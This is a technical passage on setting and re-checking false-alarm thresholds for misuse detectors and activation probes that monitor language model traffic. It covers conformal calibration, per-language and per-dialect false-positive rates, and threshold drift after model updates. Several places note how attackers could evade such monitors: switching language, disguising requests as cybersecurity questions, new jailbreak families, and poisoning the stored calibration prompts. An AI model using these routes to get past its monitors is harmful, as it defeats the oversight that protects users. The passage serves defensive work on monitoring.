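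Reweighting cannot supply a kind of request that the calibration set lacks. As *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, the method assumes that every new input had some probability of appearing under the calibration distribution. The first users to paste in whole code repositories would violate this assumption. Another problem is that the classifier learns from unlabelled traffic, which includes attacks. During a wave of attacks, benign calibration requests that resemble them get more weight, which can raise the threshold just when the operator needs it to stay low.

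The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration samples, and certifying a single threshold can take far more data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the largest weight is 21 and simple bounds are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. For a 0.1% budget at 95% confidence, the minimum sample would then grow from 2,995 to about 63,000.

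As a practical compromise, the operator can weight the calibration scores by a simple observable variable, such as the language of the request or the product it came from. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this when a low-dimensional variable drives the whole shift. It corrects for changes in the mix of languages or products, but not for changes within a given language or product. The operator could also estimate the ratio from the score alone, but the reweighted calibration scores would then reproduce the score distribution of current traffic, including attacks.

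### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid density ratios by correcting the threshold from observed errors. Applied to false alarms, their method works with a changing level $\alpha_t$ and sets the threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores. After each benign request, the level becomes

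$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a false alarm lowers the level by 99 times as much as a correctly passed request raises it, so the level balances when one benign request in 100 raises an alarm.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. After $N$ benign requests,

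$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{N\gamma} .$$

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$. With a 1% budget and the level starting at 1%, the right-hand side is about $199/N$, so the average FPR is guaranteed to be within half a percentage point of the budget after 40,000 benign requests. Because this is a long-run average, a detector that raised far too many alarms for a week and none for the next could satisfy it.

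The step size becomes a serious problem at strict budgets. With a 0.1% budget and $\gamma = 0.005$, one false alarm moves the level from 0.1% to about −0.4%. A negative level means an infinite threshold, so the detector raises no alarms for about the next 800 benign requests. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.0001 avoids this, but it then takes ten million benign requests to guarantee an average false-alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the budget. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that the earlier theory ties the best step size to how much the ideal level varies over time, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

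The method also needs to know whether each decision was an error. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of stock prices, where the correct answer arrives the next trading day. For a misuse detector, labels arrive late or not at all. Because misuse is rare, an operator can assume with little error that unflagged requests are benign, so controlling the FPR requires labels only for the alarms. But reviewers may take days to label these, and they might never review requests that the system refused automatically. A service with a million requests a day and a two-day review delay would handle two million requests before the first correction. Counting unreviewed alarms as false would remove the delay, but a surge of attacks would then look like a surge of false alarms and raise the threshold.

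Recalibration is also harder when only flagged requests get labels. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies systems that get feedback on whether an output was wrong only if they release it. Adaptive conformal inference can't restore its error target under a shift in such systems, because the risk of a region can be measured only by releasing outputs there, and the resulting errors count against the target. Similarly, operators can count the benign requests just below a detector's threshold only by lowering the threshold and raising alarms on them. Controlling the miss rate would be harder still, since it requires labels for harmful requests that the detector missed.

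### Risk control for monitors

Conformal risk control extends the rank argument from false alarms to other losses that move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it for monitors that check a response or conversation as it unfolds and flag the whole sequence if any step looks unsafe enough. If $\hat R(T)$ is the share of $n$ safe calibration sequences that threshold $T$ would flag, they choose the lowest threshold for which

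$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(T) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

For false alarms, this is the same as computing a conformal p-value from the highest score in each sequence. Both rules allow at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ false alarms in the calibration set. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a high-confidence version with the same kind of guarantee as the order-statistic bound.

In the experiments on harmful content, the false-alarm rate stayed within its targets on two datasets. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier supplying the scores had been trained on similar data. Detection stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had deliberately attacked a language model, where the scores came from the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard. The quality of the scores mattered more for detection than the choice of calibration rule. The method assumes that calibration and deployment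 data are exchangeable, and these experiments didn't test what happens when they aren't.

The same method can limit the miss rate. The operator replaces the safe sequences with harmful ones and chooses the highest threshold that satisfies the inequality. With 99 harmful examples and a 10% limit, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. That threshold also determines the FPR, which was high in Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning when the permitted miss rate was low.

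### New attack families

A limit on the miss rate holds only for attacks that are exchangeable with the ones in the calibration set. The rank argument fails at its first step for a new attack family, because prompts from that family are not equally likely to hold each rank among the known attacks. If they all score below every known attack, the total-variation distance is 100%, and the bound allows a miss rate of 100% no matter how many known attacks are in the calibration set.

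In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the underlying model's activations to compute a separate conformal p-value for each known source of attacks. They prove that each p-value is valid for new prompts from the same source, and state explicitly that its distribution is not guaranteed for prompts from any other source. This restriction also makes the p-values useful for detecting new attacks, because a run of prompts with small p-values for every known source probably comes from an unknown one.

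An operator could treat whole attack families as the exchangeable units. Suppose the operator measures the detection rate on 12 families not used to train the probe or choose its threshold. If a thirteenth family came from the same population, it would have a 1 in 13 chance of having the lowest detection rate. However, attackers develop new methods because existing ones get caught, so the true chance is probably higher, and the operator cannot measure how much higher from a calibration set of past attacks.

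## Measuring false alarms by language, subject and user group

A detector can meet its false-positive budget overall and still flag one group of users far too often. In the earlier example, the false-positive rate (FPR) was 0.5% for general requests and 5.5% for cybersecurity questions, which made up 10% of benign traffic. The overall rate was 1%, but cybersecurity questions accounted for 55% of the false alarms. If a group makes up a share $q$ of benign traffic, its FPR can be as high as the overall FPR divided by $q$. With an overall rate of 1%, the detector could flag every benign request in a language that accounts for 1% of benign traffic.

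### Choosing and testing the groups

The operator should choose the groups before looking at any alarms. Language, subject, product and input format are good candidates because the operator can usually identify them from the request. Dialect is harder to identify, so testing it usually requires prompts from speakers whose dialect is known.

One of Gao's results shows why the choice should come first. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, Gao's text monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 75 cases (an FPR of 2.67%) at the 5% budget. Both were among the 14 cases in the Slack suite, which gives that suite an FPR of 14.29%. The activation monitors raised no false alarms at this budget. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the Slack rate runs from 1.8% to 43%. If the two alarms had fallen on cases at random, both would have landed in Slack about 3% of the time, and both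 would have landed in the same suite, whichever it was, more often than that. The result justifies testing Slack again with more cases, but it doesn't establish that the monitor has a different false alarm rate there.

Each group needs its own benign sample. Certifying a 1% FPR at 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent benign examples, and a random sample would have to contain about 60,000 requests to include that many from a group with 0.5% of traffic. Sampling small groups more heavily takes fewer requests, but the operator must then weight each group by its true share of traffic when estimating the overall FPR. The operator should also report an interval for every group. For example, 11 alarms on 200 benign prompts give a measured FPR of 5.5% and a 95% interval from 2.8% to 9.6%, which excludes 1% but leaves the true rate uncertain.

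Testing many groups will make some look bad by chance. With 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval misses its group's true rate. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of groups. Each certificate then needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the minimum number of benign examples per group from 299 to 597. Gao notes that the order-statistic guarantee doesn't hold for several suites at once without such a correction.

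### Alarming words and sensitive subjects

Most direct measurements of activation probes by group concern subject matter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious prompts and ordinary benign ones, then tested them on XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe prompts.

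A second experiment separated the effects of wording and meaning. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models still flagged between 64% and 79% of the prompts in two such collections. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes flagged between 0% and 17%. The probes had evidently learned to respond to how people phrase harmful requests as well as to particular words.

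Training on benign prompts with alarming words doesn't fully prevent false alarms. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where such words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of those from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

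| Study | Benign prompts | FPR of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | XSTest, safe prompts | 40% to 80% |
| Doda | XSTest, safe prompts | 23% to 36% |
| Tsatsos | OR-Bench, harmless but alarming | 29% to 42% |
| Tsatsos | Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Short cybersecurity prompts | 6.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% |

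The rates in the first four rows depend heavily on the thresholds, which were not set to meet a false-positive budget. Tsatsos, for instance, used the probe's default of 0.5 on the sigmoid output. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but would also miss much of the misuse. The probes' AUROC for separating OR-Bench's toxic prompts from its harmless ones was between 0.67 and 0.84. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with a 1% FPR on the harmless prompts would detect about 4% to 18% of the toxic ones.

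Other kinds of detector can have much lower false positive rates (FPRs) on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.8% for its own guardrail, Arbiter.

Alarming language is common in some kinds of legitimate work and personal writing, so these false alarms affect some groups of users more than others. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that its probes' false positives were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis, so a detector with this weakness would tend to flag people who are trying to help.

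### Languages

Few published studies measure the false-positive rates of activation probes by language. Two studies that compare scores across languages reach different conclusions about whether a new threshold is enough.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured how strongly activations pointed in a "harmfulness direction" learned from ten widely used languages. In languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Khmer, harmful prompts scored lower on average but usually remained well separated from harmless ones. A shared threshold would therefore miss more misuse in those languages. Choosing a threshold for each language from just one or two examples per class often improved classification. However, Aziz et al. chose these thresholds to maximise F1, and so few examples can't set a threshold for a 1% false-positive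 rate.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that probes appeared to separate harmful from harmless prompts well because the harmless prompts were too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. One comparison used ordinary instructions as the benign class, and the other used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other. The last column of the table gives the detection rate that each XSTest result would imply if scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

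| Language | AUROC, ordinary benign prompts | AUROC, XSTest | Implied detection at 1% FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% |

Even these results are probably too favourable, because the probe was trained on the English original of every translated test prompt. When Tsatsos withheld whole types of XSTest prompt from training, the AUROC in English was only 0.88 to 0.93. Poor translation may explain part of the decline for Amharic, but Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality by an automatic measure, and the AUROC for Vietnamese was 0.981.

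The two studies are compatible if most benign traffic is plainly harmless. A separate Swahili threshold could then work for ordinary requests but fail for a Swahili-speaking nurse who asks about overdoses.

Text classifiers provide more direct evidence about false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 46 languages and gives its developers' own error rates for the smaller of two versions:

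| Language group | FPR | Missed harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The English figures come from different benchmarks, so the gap between English and the other groups partly reflects the choice of test prompts. The differences among the other groups are still large. The first three non-English groups have more false alarms and fewer misses, which suggests that their scores are too high for the threshold in use. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite shift, so an operator can't assume that an unfamiliar language will lower the scores.

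The training data may explain part of the difference in false alarms between languages. HaloGuard's developers initially translated only harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts too, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

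### Dialects

The evidence on dialect comes mainly from text classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two 2019 studies that found toxicity detectors trained on Twitter data were biased against tweets in African American English. In one, the detectors were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive. In the other, detectors trained on each of five datasets predicted higher rates of abuse for such tweets.

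Newer detectors can have similar problems. Ghimire (2025, *How AI Fails*) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave text in African American English average scores 1.8 times as high as text in Standard American English. The difference in false alarms depends on how many benign texts in each dialect score above the threshold, which can't be calculated from the ratio of average scores.

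*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. For one text filter, the gap in how often it blocked benign prompts reached 28 percentage points in Chicano English. Typing errors of similar size didn't reproduce the effect, so the cause wasn't simply unfamiliar spelling. The gaps were close to zero for Indian English, and other filters made different errors, including missing more toxic prompts. These results justify testing probes on dialects, but they don't indicate which dialects a given probe will flag too often.

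### A threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to set a threshold $T_g$ for each group $g$ from that group's benign calibration set $C_g$. The operator should use the certified rank in each group, because the plain quantile would exceed the false-alarm budget in about half of the groups.

Mondrian conformal prediction applies the conformal p-value within each group. It takes its name from the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases divide into rectangles. For a request $x$ in group $g$ with $m_g$ benign calibration examples,

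$$p_g(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i \in C_g : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{m_g+1}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $p_g(x) \le \alpha$. The earlier rank argument then applies within each group, so every group's FPR stays within the budget on average over calibration samples. The new request only has to be exchangeable with benign requests from its own group. The guarantee therefore still holds when the mix of groups changes, as long as the distribution of benign requests within each group stays the same.

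Both methods assume that each request belongs to exactly one group, but a cybersecurity question in Hindi belongs to two. Treating every combination as its own group quickly increases the amount of data needed. Ten languages, eight subjects and three products give 240 combinations, and certifying a 1% FPR in each takes at least 71,760 benign examples, before any correction for multiple tests. Applying the highest threshold among a request's groups requires less data. Every group stays within its FPR limit because the threshold applied to a request is never below that of any of its groups, but detection falls for requests in several groups.

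### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is designed for overlapping groups. It requires stated probabilities of harm to be accurate within every group as well as overall. If $\hat p(x)$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, then for every group $g$ and every stated value $v$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-\hat p(x) \mid x \in g,\ \hat p(x)=v\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon .$$

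A standard way to achieve this is to find a group and a range of probabilities where the average error exceeds $\varepsilon$, shift the group's probabilities in that range by the average error, and repeat. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by at least $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest share of traffic in any corrected set. Since the mean squared error starts at no more than 1, the process stops after at most $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ corrections.

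Accurate probabilities don't equalise false alarms. A group with many borderline requests will still have a higher FPR at a shared cut-off. To control false alarms directly, the operator can apply the same idea to the threshold and let each group adjust it:

$$T(x) = t_0 + \sum_g t_g\,\mathbf{1}[x \in g].$$

With $t_0 = 2.3$ and adjustments of 0.5 for Hindi and 1.0 for cybersecurity, a cybersecurity question in Hindi would have a threshold of 3.8. The operator chooses the adjustments that minimise

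$$\sum_i \Big[(1-\alpha)\,\big(s_i-T(x_i)\big)_+ + \alpha\,\big(T(x_i)-s_i\big)_+\Big]$$

over the benign calibration examples, where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Raising $t_g$ slightly adds $\alpha$ to the total for each example in the group below its threshold and removes $1-\alpha$ for each one above. These effects balance when a share $\alpha$ of the group lies above, so every group meets the budget in the calibration data, apart from a few examples exactly at the threshold. Combinations such as cybersecurity questions in Hindi have no such guarantee unless the operator adds them as groups.

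| Method | What it controls | Examples needed per group | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold per group | FPR, with 95% confidence in each group | 299 benign for a 1% budget | Use the highest threshold |
| Mondrian conformal | FPR, on average over calibration samples | 99 benign for a 1% budget | Use the highest threshold |
| Additive thresholds | FPR, approximately | About 1,600 benign to check a 1% FPR to ±0.5 points | Built in |
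| Multicalibration | Probabilities of harm | About 400 labelled per probability range, for ±5 points near 0.5 | Built in |

Multicalibration also needs harmful examples from every group, which may be impossible to collect for a small language.

### Unequal detection and users who switch groups

Equalizing false-positive rates across groups can make their detection rates unequal. In the opening example, suppose benign scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean for general requests is 0. The two false-positive rates then imply a shared threshold of 2.58 and a mean of 0.98 for benign cybersecurity questions. Suppose also that scores for harmful requests have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation in both groups.

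| Policy | FPR, general | FPR, cybersecurity | Detection, general | Detection, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 1% FPR overall | 0.5% | 5.5% | 66% | 66% |
| Separate thresholds, 1% FPR in each group | 1% | 1% | 75% | 38% |
| One threshold, at most 1% FPR in each group | 0.05% | 1% | 38% | 38% |

With separate thresholds, the detector raises fewer false alarms on legitimate security researchers but misses many more cyberattack requests. Overall detection rises from 66% to 71% if a tenth of misuse concerns cybersecurity, but falls to 56% if half does. An operator may reasonably accept more false alarms in a group where misuse is especially dangerous or common, as Kramár and colleagues did for cybersecurity. The operator should then set an explicit false-alarm budget for that group, because an overall rate would not show the group's higher rate.

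Separate thresholds do more harm when attackers can choose their group. Someone who can disguise any harmful request as a cybersecurity question is detected 66% of the time under the first policy and 38% under the second. Changing language is even easier, because the attacker only has to translate the request. The rule of applying the highest threshold makes this worse, because adding a Hindi sentence to an English request might get it a more lenient threshold.

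*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 language model configurations in ten languages, and 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English. Attackers therefore wouldn't always choose an obscure language. The study measured the models' own refusals, so a detector's weakest language could be different. The operator has to measure the miss rate in each language for the specific detector and model.

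A second classifier that checks the probe's alarms can reduce false alarms in a group while the probe keeps one threshold for everyone, so attackers don't get a higher threshold to exploit. If the second classifier confirms 5% of the false alarms on cybersecurity questions, the FPR on those questions falls from 5.5% to about 0.3%. The operator still has to test both stages in each language, because a second classifier with error rates like HaloGuard's would confirm many of the false alarms in Hindi.

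## Re-checking the threshold after a model update

A threshold is set for one model. When the operator replaces that model with a new release, fine-tunes it or compresses it, the false-positive rate (FPR) can immediately change several-fold. This drift is easier to measure than drift caused by a change in traffic, because the operator can run the same prompts through the old and new models and compare the scores.

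### Why identical prompts get different scores

Further training changes a model's weights, so an unchanged prompt produces new activations, while the probe still applies its old weights and rescaling constants. If $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ are the averaged and rescaled activations of prompt $x$ in the old and new models, its score changes by

$$s'(x)-s(x) = w^\top\big(z'(x)-z(x)\big).$$

Let $d$ be the average of $z'(x)-z(x)$ over benign prompts. The mean benign score moves by $w^\top d = \|w\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and the probe's weight vector $w$. Only the component of $d$ along $w$ affects the mean score, but ordinary training does not keep that component at zero.

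A change almost perpendicular to $w$ can still move the scores a long way, because activations have thousands of entries. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, $d$ had a length of 51, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations for a typical entry. Its cosine with the probe direction was only 0.041, but its component along that direction was still 2.1. The same number of steps on Alpaca's general instructions gave a component of about −0.04. Across layers, the FPR typically differed from the 1% target by a factor of about 10 after the safety training and 1.6 after the general training.

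Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they did only one training run per condition. Of the three training lengths they tried (25, 100 and 400 steps), the shortest caused the most drift, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless.

How much an update changes a model's activations is a poor guide to how much it harms the detector. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, with no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. The activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard similarity index at every layer, yet Shire and Kim's probe raised about three times as many false alarms on the newer model.

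### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim's main experiment covers 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset. For each combination, they trained a linear probe on the old model, set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate on held-out benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. They averaged the results over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

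The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. These cells show the range:

| Update | Dataset | FPR after ÷ before | Detection before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
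| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruct | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million benign requests. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) An operator who tested only harmful prompts would have seen detection double and might have thought the update was an improvement.

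The change from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. False alarms almost disappeared, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This was the only such case, which is too little evidence to estimate how often updates make a detector too lenient.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) treats an AUROC drop of at least 0.05, or a final AUROC below 0.70, as a sign that a monitor has gone stale. None of the 18 cells met either criterion, and no cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

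Some of the smaller increases are uncertain. In four of the 10 cells where the FPR at least doubled, the central 95% of ratios across the random divisions extended below two. With a looser 5% target, the FPR at least doubled in only five cells, because five others had ratios just above two at 1% and just below it at 5%. A looser target still doesn't make the threshold safe. A 5% threshold is less noisy, and in a separate test on seven Aegis cells, the drift clearly exceeded the threshold's noise in six cells at 5% and in two at 1%.

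The overall FPR can also change little while the rate for some kinds of benign prompt changes a lot. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall FPR rose by a factor of only 1.2, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts. With the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the share of these prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. Therefore, the operator has to repeat the tests by language and subject after an update, even if the overall rate looks normal.

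### Why the 18 cells don't give a failure rate

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine Phase 1 cells but in only two of the nine Phase 2 cells. It fell by more than half in one other Phase 2 cell.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Base model | Instruct model, with one exception |
| Update | Mostly base to instruct | New instruct release or later training stage |
| Input | Raw prompt | Prompt in the model's chat template, with one exception |
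| Choice of updates | No written rule | Rule fixed before the test scores existed |

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Instruct models are not usually given raw prompts without one, so some of the Phase 1 drift may come from the input format instead of the update. In three Phase 2 cells, including both where the FPR doubled, the template or the default system text changed along with the weights, so format may have contributed to the drift there too. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the last position of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, neither cell's FPR doubled, although that analysis also selected new layers.

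Among the six Phase 2 cells with an unchanged format, only the Mistral v0.2 update changed the FPR by a factor of two or more. These six most closely resemble an operator's upgrade from one chat model to the next, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate, and some of the updates also changed the model's configuration.

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 conference submission that suggests threshold drift depends on the kind of update. The study tested probes trained on the base and later checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR. Rankings held but thresholds drifted, and they drifted less after updates to a post-trained model than after updates to a base model.

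### A model with two numbers

Shire and Kim explain most of the change in FPR with two quantities, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model assumes that the update shifts and stretches the distribution of scores without changing its shape, so an old score $s$ becomes

$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

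This exceeds the frozen threshold $T$ when

$$s > \mu_0 + (T-\mu_1)\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

The new FPR is therefore the share of old benign scores above this adjusted threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{new}} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

Suppose benign scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.326 gives a 1% FPR. An update then raises the mean by 0.5 and multiplies the standard deviation by 1.2. The threshold is now $(2.326-0.5)/1.2 = 1.52$ standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR is 6.4%. In the earlier examples, the shift alone gave 3.4% and the stretch alone gave 2.6%.

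Before they had any Phase 2 test scores, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would match the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90.5%, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the shift. Many combinations were easy because the FPR had barely changed. In the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. The model takes its means and standard deviations from the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces, so although the test shows that two numbers describe the change well, it doesn't show that anyone can forecast the change before running the updated model.

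### A check on stored benign prompts

An operator can turn the model into a check that needs no new labels, provided they kept the benign prompts that set the threshold:

1. Run the stored prompts through the new model and score them with the old probe.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the old scores and of the new ones.
3. Estimate the factor by which the FPR has changed,

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

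4. Treat the threshold as damaged if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

In the worked example, $G$ is 6.4. If scores are normally distributed and the target FPR is 1%, a uniform upward shift of only 0.27 standard deviations doubles the FPR.

Shire and Kim tested this estimated-rate check on 156 combinations of update and layer from Phase 1. They used separate benign prompts to determine whether the FPR had really doubled or halved. Sensitivity is the share of damaged combinations that a check flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged combinations that it passes.

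| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, $G$ | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of alarms on the stored prompts | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two whole distributions, so it also detects changes too small to matter. For example, a uniform shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise the FPR only from 1% to 1.7%, but the test would usually detect it with 1,000 prompts.

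Direct counting measures the rate the operator cares about without assuming that scores are normally distributed. It is noisy with small samples, since only about ten of 1,000 prompts score above a 1% threshold. With 200 prompts, the estimated rate distinguished damaged from undamaged combinations better than direct counting did. An operator can compute both from a single pass of the stored prompts through the new model, and trust the count more as the stored set grows.

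The estimated rate is less reliable when scores have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. When Shire and Kim added artificial uniform shifts to the scores, specificity fell to 0.568. Most of the false alarms came from downward shifts, and direct counting raised fewer false alarms on those shifts. This weakness could be worse at a 0.1% budget, because the formula then depends on a more distant part of the tail.

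The table's figures also have no confidence intervals, and the 156 combinations come from only seven updates. About two thirds of the combinations were damaged. If only one update in ten did damage, about half of the alarms from a check with the same sensitivity and specificity would be false. This is tolerable because a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary recalibration. Scores on benign prompts do not measure how well the detector catches misuse, so the operator should also score the labelled harmful prompts kept from the original test.

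### Setting the threshold again

If the FPR has moved, the operator can recompute the threshold from the new scores of the same stored prompts, without changing the probe. In the nine Phase 1 cells, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Using fresh benign prompts from the same population worked about as well. Shire and Kim also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe, and its threshold drifted and recovered similarly.

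These averages do not show sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, the true FPR at a new 1% threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the operator should apply the order-statistic rule to the new scores. With 1,000 prompts, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which gives an average FPR of about 0.5%.

Restoring the FPR doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the cell with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it at the frozen threshold, and 35.1% at the new threshold. The apparent gain came entirely from the higher FPR, and the probe had become slightly worse at separating the classes. On WildGuardMix, the same update lowered detection from 71.3% to 62.6% once the FPR was back at 1%. In the other seven cells, detection was close to or above its old level.

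Fine-tuning a model can degrade a probe so much that resetting the threshold is not enough and the operator needs a new probe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a test of probes on models fine-tuned with a few examples. Resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts gave false positive rates between 4% and 9% against a 5% target. Sampling error alone could explain most of that spread. But the lowest accuracy across the tests rose only from 50.0% to 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

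A single new threshold also can't correct changes that affect only some groups. In the Phi-3.5 case, the overall FPR had barely changed, so the new threshold would be close to the old one and most of the extra false alarms on XSTest would remain.

The stored prompts must still resemble current benign traffic. In the anonymous study, resetting the threshold on benign prompts from a different population left the FPR off target. Operators must also protect the stored set, because an attacker who can add a few high-scoring prompts to it can raise the new threshold. Repairs that use live traffic don't need a stored set, but they are sensitive to changes in the prevalence of misuse.

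### Updates that damage the ranking

Duan's benchmark shows larger losses of ranking than Shire and Kim's results. It covers two small models (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four monitors, which detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained linear probes at six layers, froze them, and applied up to twelve updates to each model, which produced 2,520 test cases. The updates were either quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, or fine-tuning with LoRA. QLoRA is LoRA fine-tuning applied to a model that is already quantised.

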